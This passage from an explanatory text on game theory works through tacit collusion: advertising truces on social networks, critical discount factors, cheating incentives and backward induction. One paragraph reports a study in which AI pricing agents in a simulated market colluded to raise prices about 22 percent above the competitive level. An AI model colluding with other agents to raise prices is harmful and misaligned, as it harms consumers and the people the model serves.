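Suppose the consumer's leaning starts at 0.6, with the same costs, a ρ of 3 and five campaigns. If the firms never advertised, Firm 1 would earn 1.8 a round and Firm 2 would earn 1.2. Firm 2 can earn more by competing. In the first campaign it buys 0.93 units of advertising for about 0.47, which brings the leaning down to 1/3, and it earns 1.53 that round and 1.67 in each later round. So Firm 2 rejects a plan to stop advertising from the start, even though that plan would give the two firms their highest combined earnings.

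After one campaign, however, the leaning is at 1/3, and each firm gains 1/3 a round by stopping. The table gives each firm's average profit per campaign for every possible length of the competition phase.

| Competitive campaigns (K1) | Firm 1's average profit | Firm 2's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 1.71 |
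| 5 (never stop) | 0.72 | 1.64 |

Every plan that stops after one to four campaigns is better for both firms than competing throughout, so it is sustainable in Varma and colleagues' sense. The first campaign moves enough customers to Firm 2 that Firm 2 will accept a freeze. Each further campaign costs both firms money without moving any more customers.

Firm 1 does badly under this plan compared with a truce at the start, and would no doubt argue for one. But it would soon lose its extra customers to competition anyway, so it could never realistically have expected to get 1.80.

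The firms can also reach this range without a full campaign by both, and for less money. Suppose that Firm 1 never advertises and Firm 2 buys 0.4 units, at a cost of 0.2. The leaning falls to 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43, which is inside the range, and neither firm advertises after that. Over five campaigns Firm 1 averages 1.29 and Firm 2 averages 1.67, both above what they get from constant competition. Firm 2 would prefer the plan with one competitive campaign, which gives it 1.91, and Firm 1 would much prefer the one-sided campaign. Without an agreement, it is hard to see how they would settle on a partial transfer of customers. Competing first at least comes naturally to rivals, although they then have to stop.

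### The simulation

Varma and colleagues simulate the plan on a network of 50 consumers, keeping the costs at 1 for Firm 1 and 0.5 for Firm 2. The consumers are arranged in a line of ten blocks of five. Links between neighboring blocks have a weight of 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, so the blocks at the front have the most influence. The consumers' initial leanings rise steadily along the line from 0.41 to 0.90, with an average of about 0.65. There are five campaigns, one unit of time apart.

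When the firms compete throughout, all the leanings come within 0.01 of 1/3 by the fifth campaign. Both firms keep advertising to the first consumer in the line, who has a lot of influence. They advertise to the fifteenth only while that consumer's leaning is far from 1/3. The fiftieth gets no advertising, and that consumer's leaning slowly follows those of the neighbors.

For every K1 from 1 to 4, both firms earn more over the five campaigns if they stop advertising early. But as with the single consumer at 0.6, Firm 2 needs some competition before they stop, at least if it cares about the long run. Talk cannot take any leaning below the lowest initial one in the network, so if the firms never advertised, every leaning would stay at 0.41 or above. Firm 2 would then earn less than 0.59 × 50 = 29.5 per campaign, while competition eventually gives it about 30.

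Varma and colleagues also compare the firms' profits in a single campaign once the leanings have settled, for networks of three sizes.

| Number of consumers | Firm 1, competing | Firm 1, silent | Firm 2, competing | Firm 2, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 17 | 30 | 34 |
| 100 | 28 | 33 | 61 | 66 |
| 200 | 58 | 67 | 124 | 132 |

The last digits are a little unreliable. The values of ρ add up to the number of consumers, so the two silent profits in each row should total 50, 100 and 200 respectively, but they total 51, 99 and 199.

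In each row, the two firms gain almost the same amount when they stop advertising: 4 each with 50 consumers, 5 each with 100, and 9 and 8 with 200. This matches the formula for W, since both firms waste the same amount on every consumer they compete for. The smaller firm gains more in proportion to its profit. With 50 consumers, stopping raises Firm 1's profit by about 31 percent and Firm 2's by 13 percent. With 200, it raises them by about 16 and 6 percent.

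These are gains per campaign after the shares have settled, so they show the plan at its best. A firm that stopped advertising after four of five campaigns would get these gains only once.

### A condition for networks

In a network, the firms' shares keep changing after the advertising stops because consumers go on talking. To be sure that both firms gain, one has to allow for how the shares might change. Varma and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this, and its logic is simple enough to reconstruct.

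Suppose every leaning is within ε (epsilon) of η when the advertising stops. If the firms stay silent, talk keeps every leaning within that distance. If they compete instead, the leanings stay within it for the same reasons that they converge. A consumer's leaning under silence can therefore differ from their leaning under competition by at most 2ε, so a firm that chooses silence loses at most 2ε times the sum of all the ρ's in revenue in a round.

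Against this, silence saves the firm its advertising. It saves at least what it would have spent on the most influential consumer, whose ρ is ρmax. Write η1 = η and η2 = 1 − η for the two firms' long-run shares. Firm i would have bought ηiρmax/(λ1 + λ2) units minus its head start with that consumer, and the head start is at most ηi + ε. Both firms therefore gain if, for each of them,

2ε × (sum of ρ) ≤ λi × [ηi(ρmax/(λ1 + λ2) − 1) − ε].

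Since λiηi is the same for both firms, this simplifies to

ε ≤ Wmax / (2 × (sum of ρ) + λi),

where Wmax is the wasted spending W on the most influential consumer. The firm with the more expensive advertising has the tighter limit.

The condition is safe but very strict. For the single consumer with a ρ of 3, it allows a tolerance of 0.048, while the exact long-run rule allows 0.111. It is even stricter in large networks, because it adds up possible losses over all the consumers but counts savings on only one. In the simulation with 50 consumers, each firm saves about 4 in total, so the tolerance can be at most about 0.05. Yet both firms already gain by stopping after the first campaign, even though the leanings took five campaigns to settle.

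A less cautious rule works for firms that expect to stay silent for a long time. Talk eventually brings all the consumers to a common leaning, and both firms gain if that leaning is within

(total W over all consumers the firms fight over) / (sum of ρ)

of η. With the rounded figures from the simulation, this comes to about 0.08 for 50 consumers and a little over 0.04 for 200. The common leaning would have to end up between roughly 0.25 and 0.41 in the smaller network, and between 0.29 and 0.38 in the larger one.

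The bound in the preprint by Varma and colleagues is too loose. It omits the head start ηi from the calculation of what a firm would have spent, so it overstates the savings. (It also uses a firm's own λ in place of the rival's, which makes no difference when the costs are equal.) For example, with one consumer, let λ1 = λ2 = 1 and ρ = 2.2, so that η is 0.5, and suppose the firms stop advertising when the leaning is 0.5499. The printed conditions allow this distance of 0.0499 from η. Without advertising, Firm 2 earns 2.2 × 0.4501 = 0.99 a round. If the firms competed, it would earn 1.00 in the first round and 1.05 in every later round, so stopping makes it worse off. The corrected condition allows a tolerance of only 0.009.

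The mistake doesn't undermine the plan, because repeated competition brings the leanings close enough to η for the corrected condition to hold. But firms may have to compete for longer before the condition guarantees a gain.

### Firms that look ahead

All of these comparisons use the competitive baseline, in which firms consider only the current campaign. Firms that looked further ahead would compete harder, because a customer won now gives the firm a head start in the next campaign. A head start replaces advertising one for one, so an extra unit of leaning now saves Firm 1 a cost of λ1 in the next campaign.

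This example has two campaigns and one consumer, the one at 1/3, with a ρ of 3 and costs of 1 and 0.5. In the second campaign, the firms play the one-shot equilibrium as before. In the first, Firm 1 acts as if the consumer were worth 3 + 1 = 4, and Firm 2 as if the consumer were worth 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. Solving the two equations again with these values shows that Firm 1 spends 0.59 and Firm 2 spends 0.48, instead of 1/3 each, and the leaning rises to 0.36.

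| Total profit over two campaigns | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competing, each campaign on its own | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Competing, looking ahead | 1.20 | 3.08 |
| Silent | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Both firms do worse under competition when they look ahead, because each tries to build a lead and their attempts largely cancel out. In this example, the usual baseline therefore understates what the firms would gain if they both stopped advertising.

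The calculation is much harder for larger networks and more campaigns. *Open-Loop Equilibrium Strategies for Dynamic Influence Maximization Game Over Social Networks* (Etesami, 2021) makes a start with a model in which each firm fixes its whole advertising schedule at the beginning, taking into account how early campaigns affect later ones. Etesami proves that an equilibrium in such schedules exists under certain conditions on the firms' profits, and that firms can find one by simulating the game many times and adjusting their spending after each run. But a firm with a fixed schedule cannot respond to what its rival does along the way. A truce depends on such responses, which Etesami leaves to later research.

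More recent work on similar networks still uses short-sighted players. In *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks*, Gentil and Bhaya (2026) study players who push a network's opinions toward different goals and replay a one-step equilibrium each round. In an example with two players and three consumers, competition raises the players' total cost by about 16.8 percent, compared with the best joint choice from the same starting point. In the advertising simulation with 50 consumers, competition lowers the firms' joint profit by a similar proportion, about 16 percent, from 51 to 43. The firms in the advertising model do best together by not advertising at all, because they are dividing a fixed amount of revenue. Gentil and Bhaya's players may instead do best together by continuing to intervene in a coordinated way, because they have goals for particular consumers' opinions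 and incur a cost when those opinions are off target.

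## When neither firm gains by cheating

The plan to compete first and then stop advertising can leave both firms better off, but it doesn't prevent one firm from advertising again while the other stays silent. A truce holds only if a cheating firm would lose more later than it gains immediately. This comparison is easiest in the truckload game, where only the firms' knowledge carries over from one week to the next.

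### A gain now against a loss later

Suppose both firms bring 3 truckloads a week and rely on Nash reversion, the threat to go back to 4 truckloads each for good if either firm cheats. In the notation of Harrington and Zhao, a firm that keeps to restraint earns a every week, which is worth a/(1 − δ). A firm that cheats earns b this week and d in every later week. Neither firm gains by cheating if

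a/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δd/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives a ≥ (1 − δ)b + δd, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (b − a)/(b − d).

The fraction on the right is the critical discount factor. In the truckload game, a is 18, b is 20 and d is 16, so the factor is 2/4, or 0.5. Because b > a > d, the fraction is always below 1, which is why sufficient patience can sustain cooperation in Friedman's theorem.

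The same condition can also be written as

b − a ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (a − d).

The left side is what the firm gains this week by cheating, and the right side is today's value of losing a − d every week from next week on. In the truckload game both differences are 2. A firm therefore holds back if all the later weeks together matter to it at least as much as this one. If it discounts only because of interest, holding back is like investing $2,000 now for a return of $2,000 a week, which is a bad investment only if the interest rate is above 100 percent a week.

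The condition does not include c, the profit of a firm that holds back alone. That profit matters a great deal to a firm deciding whether to start a truce by itself, but once both firms are holding back, a firm considering cheating compares only a, b and d.

Under Nash reversion, a firm cannot do better with a more elaborate scheme, such as cheating for three weeks and then making peace. Its rival brings 4 truckloads from the second week on, whatever the firm does, and the best reply to 4 is 4. Osaka City University's *Infinitely Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general rule, known as the one-deviation principle. If a player cannot gain by departing from its strategy for any single round and then returning to it, it cannot gain from a longer departure either.

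The critical discount factor depends on the threat firms use to deter cheating. When the firms can choose only 3 or 4 truckloads, they have no harsher threat available, so no other threat would lower the factor below 0.5. When firms can punish each other more harshly, for example with a short price war, less patient firms may be able to keep a truce.

### Prices and quantities

When two sellers of identical goods compete on price, b is 2a and d is zero, so the critical discount factor is again 1/2.

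Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report on mergers for the European Commission, extend this to n firms. Each firm gets 1/n of the monopoly profit π while the truce lasts, and a cheat takes all of it for one round. The critical discount factor is then

(π − π/n)/π = 1 − 1/n.

An extra competitor makes cheating more attractive because a cheating firm can take more customers from others and has a smaller share to lose. If δ is 0.6, two firms can keep the monopoly price, but three cannot keep any price above cost.

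When firms compete in quantities, a cheat cannot take the whole market. Let the truckload firms bring any amount they like. Against a rival that brings 3, the best reply is 4.5 truckloads, which earns 20.25. The critical discount factor is

(20.25 − 18)/(20.25 − 16) = 2.25/4.25 = 9/17,

or about 0.53. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.15/6.207 Networks Problem Set #9* reaches the same 9/17 with a different demand curve. The size of the market cancels out, so the figure applies to any two firms that choose quantities, have the same constant cost and face a demand curve that is a straight line.

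MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on implicit cartels, covers the same game with any number of firms. Its condition simplifies to

δ ≥ (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1).

| Number of firms | Critical δ, prices | Critical δ, quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

With two firms, restraint is slightly harder to sustain when they choose quantities than when they choose prices, because a firm that cheats on quantity still earns 16 a week after cooperation ends. With three or more firms, restraint is easier to sustain in quantities because cheating raises profit by a smaller proportion. Three firms that share the monopoly output bring 2 truckloads each and earn 12 each. One that cheats can raise its profit to 16, a gain of a third, while a firm that undercuts two others on price triples its profit. In both kinds of market,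 the critical value approaches 1 as the number of firms grows.

These figures assume that every firm sees the others' actions immediately. They also cover only whether a truce would hold, and a large group may find it as hard to reach a truce without talking as to keep one. Ivaldi and colleagues consider that intuitive but note that economists have written little about it.

### Settling for less restraint

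Firms that are too impatient to share the monopoly profit may still be able to keep up a smaller cut in output. If each truckload firm brings e truckloads fewer than the 4 of the one-shot equilibrium, a firm that cheats gains 2.25e² in the week it cheats and then loses 4e − 2e² in every later week.

| Cut by each firm (e) | Gain from cheating | Loss in each later week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
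| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

Halving the cut reduces the temptation to a quarter but leaves most of the reward. The temptation almost disappears for small cuts, because the best reply to a rival that brings nearly 4 is itself close to 4. A firm loses very little by moving slightly away from its best reply, but it gains noticeably when its rival cuts back.

Any amount of patience therefore supports some restraint. The smallest output that both firms will keep to is

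q = (36 − 20δ)/(9 − δ),

as long as δ is no more than 9/17. With δ at 0.2, the firms can bring 3.64 truckloads each and earn 17.2. Firms that could choose only between 3 and 4 truckloads had no self-enforcing way to hold back permanently at that discount factor. At 0.3 the output falls to 3.45 and the profit rises to 17.6. More patient firms bring less and earn more, as the MIT chapter points out, and their customers pay for it.

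This works whenever firms can adjust their actions smoothly and each firm's action affects the other's profit. The Osaka slides state it as a general result for two firms. It fails when firms set prices for identical goods, because even a tiny undercut wins every customer. At any shared price above cost, up to the monopoly price, cheating doubles a firm's profit, so lowering the target price does not reduce the critical discount factor. If the firms cannot sustain the monopoly price, they cannot sustain any price above cost. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that this all-or-nothing outcome is peculiar to their simple example. Most real products differ at least a little, and firms that sell them can usually fall back on an intermediate price.

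### The less willing firm

When firms differ, each has its own critical discount factor, and a truce holds only if each firm's δ is at least that high. A modest difference in what the firms earn can make these critical values very different. For example, an uneven split of 3.3 and 2.7 truckloads earns the firms 19.8 and 16.2. Firm 1 will keep to this plan if its δ is at least 0.32. Firm 2 needs a δ of at least 0.93, because it could earn 18.9 by cheating and would lose only 0.2 a week afterwards.

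Price competition shows the same pattern. A firm with a share s of the market gets s of the profit if it holds back and all of it if it cheats, so its critical discount factor is 1 − s. With a split of 70 to 30, the smaller firm needs a δ of at least 0.7. But Ivaldi and colleagues caution against giving market shares too much weight. Two firms with the same product and the same costs have no obvious reason to divide the market unevenly, so an uneven split usually reflects a deeper difference, such as in costs.

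Suppose buyers will pay up to 10 for a product that costs one firm 4 to make and the other 5. If they share the market equally at a price of 10, the low-cost firm earns 3 per unit of total sales. By cheating it earns 6 for one round. In the price war that follows, it can sell to everybody at just under 5 and earn about 1, so it gains nothing by cheating if δ is at least (6 − 3)/(6 − 1) = 0.6. The high-cost firm earns 2.5 from sharing, 5 from cheating and nothing in a price war, so it needs a δ of only 0.5.

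The firms can lower the critical δ by giving the low-cost firm more of the market. The best division gives it 54.5 percent of sales, and both firms then need a δ of about 0.545, still above the 0.5 that two equal firms need. If the low-cost firm's share were larger, the high-cost firm would need a higher δ than the low-cost firm. If the second firm's cost were above 7, the low-cost firm would earn more from a price war than from half the market, and no amount of patience would make an equal split hold.

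Better quality works the same way as lower cost, and differences in capacity have a similar effect. Suppose two firms with no running costs face 100 buyers, and one can supply 80 and the other 60. If the truce breaks down, the larger firm still earns on average what it could make from the 40 buyers its rival cannot supply. The firms do best to divide the market in proportion to capacity, about 57 to 43. Both then need a δ of at least 80/140, or about 0.57.

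Firms that compete in quantities and have unequal costs can also settle for less restraint. According to an abstract that Sokol posted, Escrihuela-Villar found that two such firms can always sustain some restraint if they are patient enough, but that the less efficient firm determines how much.

Firms can also differ in patience. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI pricing agents compete in a simulated market, and set each agent's patience through the time horizon in its instructions. Two patient agents raised prices about 22 percent above the competitive level, but a patient agent paired with a short-sighted one raised them only about 10 percent. The mixed pair's smaller increase fits the theory in direction but less well in size, since a strict threat of Nash reversion would leave that pair with no increase at all.

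### Speed, growth and new rivals

Restraint is easier to sustain when firms react to each other quickly. If two firms set prices only once every T periods, a firm that cheats keeps the whole market for longer before the other can respond. The condition becomes δ^T ≥ 1/2, where δ is the weight on profit one period later. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, two firms can keep the monopoly price even if they set prices only once in seven years. Interest alone is therefore unlikely to end cooperation between two firms. They have more reason to worry about hidden cheating or the market disappearing.

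A large buyer can deliberately make the firms wait longer between sales. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the US government's practice of buying vaccines in bulk, which leaves more time between auctions and makes each one larger. In their model, only the longer wait matters, because if every auction is equally large, the gain from cheating and the loss afterward grow in proportion. An order much larger than those that will follow does make cheating more attractive, because the firm can win a lot now and has less to lose later.

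Market growth makes the future more valuable, just as patience does. If demand grows at a rate g per round, the critical discount factor for two firms that compete on price is

1/[2(1 + g)].

Growth of 10 percent a round lowers the minimum discount factor at which neither firm gains by cheating from 0.5 to 0.45, and a decline of 20 percent a round raises it to 0.63. The European Commission and some courts have nevertheless treated growth as an obstacle to tacit collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues suggest that the Commission and courts may have been thinking of the new competitors that growing markets attract.

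Suppose there is a chance μ (mu) in each later round that a new firm enters for that round and sells at cost, so that nobody earns anything. Without growth, the critical discount factor is 1/(2 − μ). When demand grows by 10 percent a round, an entry chance of about 18 percent offsets the growth and brings the critical discount factor back to 0.5. Growth therefore helps firms sustain a truce mainly in markets that are hard to enter, for example because of patents.

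Innovation makes restraint harder to sustain because it can end the firms' future profits. If there is a 10 percent chance each round that an outsider's new product will wipe out both firms, they need a δ of at least 0.56, instead of 0.5, for neither to gain by cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that competition authorities have less reason to worry about tacit collusion in markets driven by innovation.

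### Temporary booms

During a temporary boom, a firm that cheats gains more than usual now and risks only ordinary profits later. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argue that firms respond by holding down their prices when demand is high.

Bagwell and Wolinsky (2002), in *Game Theory and Industrial Organization*, give a simple version with two firms and no production costs. Suppose each round has either 100 or 200 buyers, with equal probability, and each buyer will pay up to $1. The firms learn the number of buyers before they set prices, but they can't use it to predict the number in the next round.

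Let δ be 0.55. If both firms always charge $1, each earns $50 in a normal round and $100 in a boom, or $75 on average. Losing $75 a round from the next round on costs a firm about $92 in today's terms. Undercutting its rival in a normal round gains a firm only $50, so it keeps charging $1. In a boom, undercutting gains it $100, which is more than the $92 it would lose, so it cheats.

The firms can save the truce by charging about 79 cents in booms and still charging $1 in normal rounds. A firm that cheats in a boom then gains $79. Average profits fall to $64 a round, but losing them would also cost the cheater $79, so neither firm gains by undercutting. To charge $1 in every round, the firms would need a δ of at least 0.57. With a δ below 0.5, they cannot keep any price above cost.

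In this model no firm cheats or punishes another, although the paper's title refers to price wars. The low price in a boom is part of the firms' tacit cooperation.

In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, an earlier version of the paper, Rotemberg and Saloner (1984) contrast this with the common belief that price wars come in recessions. They point to price wars that broke out when demand was high, among American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s. They also found that cement prices tended to rise when the economy was weak, although the industry is a textbook example of cartels falling apart in recessions. That is decent evidence against the common belief but weaker evidence for their own explanation, because prices may move against the business cycle for reasons unrelated to cheating.

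The result also depends on the assumption that demand today doesn't help predict demand tomorrow. If good and bad rounds alternate, the punishment for cheating in a boom would begin in a bad round, when the firm has less to lose. In the example with 100 and 200 buyers, the δ needed to keep the price at $1 throughout rises from 0.57 to 0.59. With longer cycles, restraint is hardest to sustain when demand is still high but about to fall. Bagwell and Wolinsky report that Borenstein and Shepard found evidence of this in the retail gasoline market. But if strong growth tends to continue, firms have more to lose in a boom and can charge more. A boom can therefore raise or lower prices, depending on how current demand compares with what the firms expect later.

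### Cheating on an advertising truce

The same test applies to the advertising truce. As before, the one consumer has a ρ of 3 and a leaning of 1/3, and a unit of advertising costs 1 for Firm 1 and 0.5 for Firm 2. Varma and colleagues do not examine cheating in their paper, so the figures below are new calculations from their rule for leanings and their profit formulas.

If neither firm advertises, Firm 1 earns 1 and Firm 2 earns 2. If Firm 1 cheats by buying a units of advertising, the leaning rises to (1/3 + a)/(1 + a). Firm 1's profit is highest when (1 + a)² = 2, so it buys 0.41 units. The leaning rises to 0.53, and Firm 1 earns 1.59 − 0.41, or about 1.17. If Firm 2 cheated instead, it would also buy 0.41 units, which would lower the leaning to 0.24, and it would earn 2.09.

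Firm 1 gains 0.17 from one round of cheating and Firm 2 gains 0.09, exactly half as much. When the leaning is at its long-run level η, the gain works out as

λi × [√(ρ/(λ1 + λ2)) − 1]²,

so it is proportional to the cost of the firm's own advertising. The firm with dearer advertising has the smaller share, and so has more customers to take.

The formula for Nash reversion does not fit this game because it assumes that every round starts afresh. Here a firm that cheats enters the competition that follows with a head start, and that competition may be fiercer than the one-shot equilibrium implies. Putting the numbers above into the formula, with the profits from constant competition, 2/3 and 5/3, in place of d, would give critical discount factors of 0.34 and 0.20, but these may be wrong.

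### Competition between firms that look ahead

The first problem is that the threat, repeating the one-shot equilibrium, is not an equilibrium here, unlike in the truckload game. Suppose δ is 0.9 and both firms play the one-shot equilibrium in every campaign, each spending 1/3. If Firm 1 spends 0.61 in one campaign instead, its profit in that campaign falls by 0.03. But the leaning rises to 0.42, so Firm 1 can spend 0.08 less in the next campaign and still end up at 1/3. That saving is worth 0.07 today, so Firm 1 gains by deviating, and Firm 2 can gain in the same way.

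To find a credible threat, one has to extend the earlier example of two forward-looking campaigns to a rivalry with no known end. A unit of leaning won now again saves Firm 1 λ1 in the next campaign, which is worth δλ1 today. It has no effect after that, because as long as both firms advertise, the leaning after a campaign does not depend on the leaning before it. Firm 1 therefore acts as if the consumer were worth ρ + δλ1, and Firm 2 as if the consumer were worth ρ + δλ2. With y and S as before, the conditions for the best amounts of advertising become

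(ρ + δλ1)(1 − y)/S = λ1 and (ρ + δλ2)y/S = λ2.

With δ at 0.9, the two values are 3.9 and 3.45. Solving the equations gives S = 2.49 and y = 0.36. Once the leaning settles there, Firm 1 spends 0.54 per campaign and Firm 2 spends 0.48.

| Profit per campaign, δ = 0.9 | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Silence at a leaning of 1/3 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| One-shot equilibrium every time | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Competition that looks ahead | 0.54 | 1.44 |

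In this equilibrium, each firm's spending depends only on the current leaning, not on which firm cheated. The equilibrium is subgame perfect because each firm's rule is a best reply to the other's from any leaning, so the firms can credibly threaten to return to it. As with two campaigns, the short-sighted baseline understates the gain from silence. The gain is 0.46 a campaign for Firm 1 and 0.56 for Firm 2, compared with 1/3 each under that baseline.

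A firm that plans to cheat also prepares for the competition that follows. With δ at 0.9, Firm 1's best way to cheat is to buy 0.61 units, a little more than it would for a single round. It earns 1.15 in that campaign and enters the next with a leaning of 0.59, which saves it some advertising. Cheating is worth 6.3 in total to Firm 1, compared with 10 for silence. For Firm 2 the figures are 15.1 and 20.

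Repeating the comparison for other discount factors shows that Firm 1 keeps to the truce if δ is at least about 0.39, and Firm 2 if δ is at least about 0.20. The truce therefore holds only if δ is at least about 0.39. Firm 1's threshold is higher than the 0.34 from the simple formula because the head start makes the punishment less severe. When firms are more patient, the fiercer competition matters more than the head start.

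As long as there is no known last campaign, both firms can therefore earn more under the truce than by competing, with neither gaining by cheating. This requires only modest patience, less than two sellers of identical goods who compete on price would need.

A somewhat larger share for Firm 1 would make the truce easier to sustain. If the firms stopped advertising at a leaning of 0.37 instead of 1/3, Firm 1 would have more to lose if the truce ended and less to gain by cheating, and the critical discount factor would fall to about 0.31. Here the firm with the higher cost needs the extra share, whereas in the example with unequal production costs the low-cost firm needed it because a price war hurt it less.

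This analysis covers one consumer and firms that can see each other's advertising. In a network, the shares may drift during the truce, which may change the temptation to cheat.

### The campaign before the truce

Cheating can also begin before the firms stop advertising. If a truce will fix each firm's market share, each wants as many customers as possible when the truce starts. A customer won in the last competitive campaign brings in revenue for as long as the truce lasts, and that revenue is worth far more than a saving on the next round of advertising.

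Suppose the leaning is 1/3, δ is 0.9, and Firm 2 will stop advertising after this campaign whatever happens. If Firm 1 spends 1/3, as the plan requires, it earns 2/3 now and 1 in each later round, for a total worth 9.7. If it spends 4.7 instead, it takes a loss this round but raises the leaning to 0.79, and its position is worth 19 even after paying for the campaign.

Firm 2 has the same incentive. If both firms knew that the truce would follow and that both would keep to it, each would spend 6.3 in the last competitive campaign. Their efforts would cancel out and leave the leaning at 1/3. An unconditional truce would leave both firms worse off than endless competition. Firm 1's profits would be worth 3.7 in total instead of 5.4, and Firm 2's would be worth 13.7 instead of 14.4.

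The firms can avoid this by making the truce depend on how they behave beforehand. If either spends more than the plan allows during the competition phase, both keep advertising. Firm 1 can then get at most 5.6 by overspending in the last competitive campaign, compared with 9.7 by following the plan. Firm 2 would get 14.6 instead of 19.7. To make this threat, however, each firm has to know how much advertising the other regards as normal competition and how much as a grab for customers.

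## When the last round is known

In the last round of a rivalry, a firm that cheats has no later profits to lose. If both firms know which round is last, they cannot deter cheating in it, so they cannot deter cheating in the round before it either, and so on back to the first. Varma and colleagues' plan runs for a fixed number of campaigns and puts the truce at the end.

### Reasoning back from the end

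Suppose the truckload firms will compete for exactly ten weeks, because the city will then close their market. In week 10, each firm earns more by bringing 4 truckloads than by bringing 3, whatever has happened before, so both bring 4. In week 9, both firms can foresee this, and nothing they do will change it, so neither has a reason to hold back and both bring 4 again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week. Game theorists call this backward induction.

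*Notes for Repeated Games* (Modica, 2025) gives the general result that if the one-shot game has only one Nash equilibrium, the only subgame-perfect outcome of a game of known length is to play that equilibrium in every round. Greater patience or a longer game doesn't change this. Even over 1,000 weeks, when constant restraint would earn each firm $2 million more than competition, the firms would compete from the first week.

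In a prisoner's dilemma, empty threats cannot sustain restraint. Rasmusen shows that every Nash equilibrium leads to aggression in every round, whether or not it is subgame perfect. When firms can bring any quantity, an empty threat could sustain restraint. Each firm might threaten to bring 12 truckloads in week 10 if the other had cheated, and both would then hold back for the first nine weeks. But neither firm has reason to believe the other's threat, because a firm that carried it out would at best earn nothing that week.

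### The last silent campaign

The advertising plan fails in the same way. In the earlier example of a single consumer whose leaning starts at 0.6, the firms compete in one campaign and then plan to stay silent for four. In the fifth and last campaign, Firm 1 can gain 0.17 by advertising and Firm 2 can gain 0.09, and neither can be punished afterward because there are no more campaigns.

Backward induction works here even though customers carry over between campaigns, because the last campaign has only one equilibrium for any given division of the market. The firms' behavior in that campaign therefore depends on how the market is divided, not on who kept the truce. In the fourth campaign, both firms expect competition to follow, so they fight for a head start, as they do in the first three.

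| Average profit over five campaigns | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compete once, then stay silent | 0.99 | 1.91 |
| One-shot equilibrium every time | 0.72 | 1.64 |
| Competition found by backward induction | 0.61 | 1.44 |

The plan is much better for both firms than either form of competition, but it isn't self-enforcing. A longer competition phase would not help, since even a truce of one campaign would have to hold in the last one. Varma and colleagues' plan sets each action by the campaign's number alone, although they let firms respond to everything that has happened. Adding a punishment would not help either, because no response to cheating can sustain the truce in this example when the last campaign is known.

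### Threats that work at the end

The result changes if the one-shot game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose the truckload firms can also sell at a second, poorer market across the river. Buyers want to compare offers, so they go only to a market where both firms are selling. Each firm earns 12 if both cross the river, but neither sells anything if they go to different markets.

| Profits (firm 1, firm 2) | 3 truckloads | 4 truckloads | Across the river |
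|---|---|---|---|
| **3 truckloads** | 18, 18 | 15, 20 | 0, 0 |
| **4 truckloads** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 | 0, 0 |
| **Across the river** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 12, 12 |

The game still has an equilibrium in which both firms bring 4 truckloads to the main market. It also has one in which both cross the river, because a firm that stayed behind would earn nothing.

Suppose the game lasts two weeks. The plan is for both firms to bring 3 truckloads in the first week and 4 in the second, but if either cheats in the first week, both cross the river in the second. Without discounting, a firm that follows the plan earns 18 + 16 = 34, and one that cheats earns 20 + 12 = 32. The threat is credible because neither firm gains by staying behind when the other crosses. With discounting, the plan is self-enforcing if δ is at least 0.5, since cheating gains 2 in the first week and loses 4 in the second.

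Over ten weeks, the firms can hold back for nine and average 17.8 a week. Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved a general version of this result in *Finitely Repeated Games*. For two players, the main condition is that, for each player, the one-shot game has two equilibria with different payoffs to that player. If this holds, the game is long enough, and the players are patient enough, they can come close to any feasible average payoffs above the minmax level.

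The difference between the equilibria need not be large. Modica describes a game in which cheating gains 1 and the worse equilibrium lowers each player's payoff by only 0.5 a round. One final round is then too short to deter cheating, and two only just offset the gain, but the players can make the final phase longer. Smith (1995) showed in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* that it is sometimes enough for one player to have two different equilibrium payoffs. The difference can be used to make that player act in ways that raise or lower the others' payoffs, which creates a threat against the others too.

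The river example has a weakness. Once a firm has cheated, both firms would rather forgive and earn 16 than cross the river and earn 12, and if they expect to forgive, the threat of crossing won't deter cheating. Benoit and Krishna (1993) study which equilibria survive this problem in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*. A threat is more credible when the firms rank the equilibria differently. Suppose there are two markets across the river, one where firm 1 would earn 18 and firm 2 would earn 12, and one where these profits are reversed. If firm 1 cheats, both go to the market where firm 1 earns 12 and firm 2 earns 18. Firm 2 would earn only 16 by forgiving, so it has no reason to do so.

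Firms that cannot communicate would find it hard to renegotiate, but also hard to settle on such a plan in the first place.

### A penny at the end

*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1996) treats any repeated game as a run of ordinary rounds followed by an end-game. The outcome depends on whether the end-game has several equilibria that the players can use as rewards and punishments. In one example, two firms compete in quantities and then have a penny to divide. Each proposes a division, and they get the money only if their proposals match. If each demands the whole penny, neither gets anything, and neither can gain by lowering its own demand.

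This is enough to support restraint when the truckload firms can choose any quantity. A firm that cheats in the last week loses its half cent, and that loss deters cheating on a tiny cut in output. If it cheated a week earlier, it would lose both the half cent and the profit from that cut, so the firms can cut a little more in that week. Without discounting, the cuts grow quickly as one works backward.

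| Weeks left, counting this one | Truckloads per firm |
|---|---|
| 1 | almost 4 |
| 2 | 3.95 |
| 3 | 3.70 |
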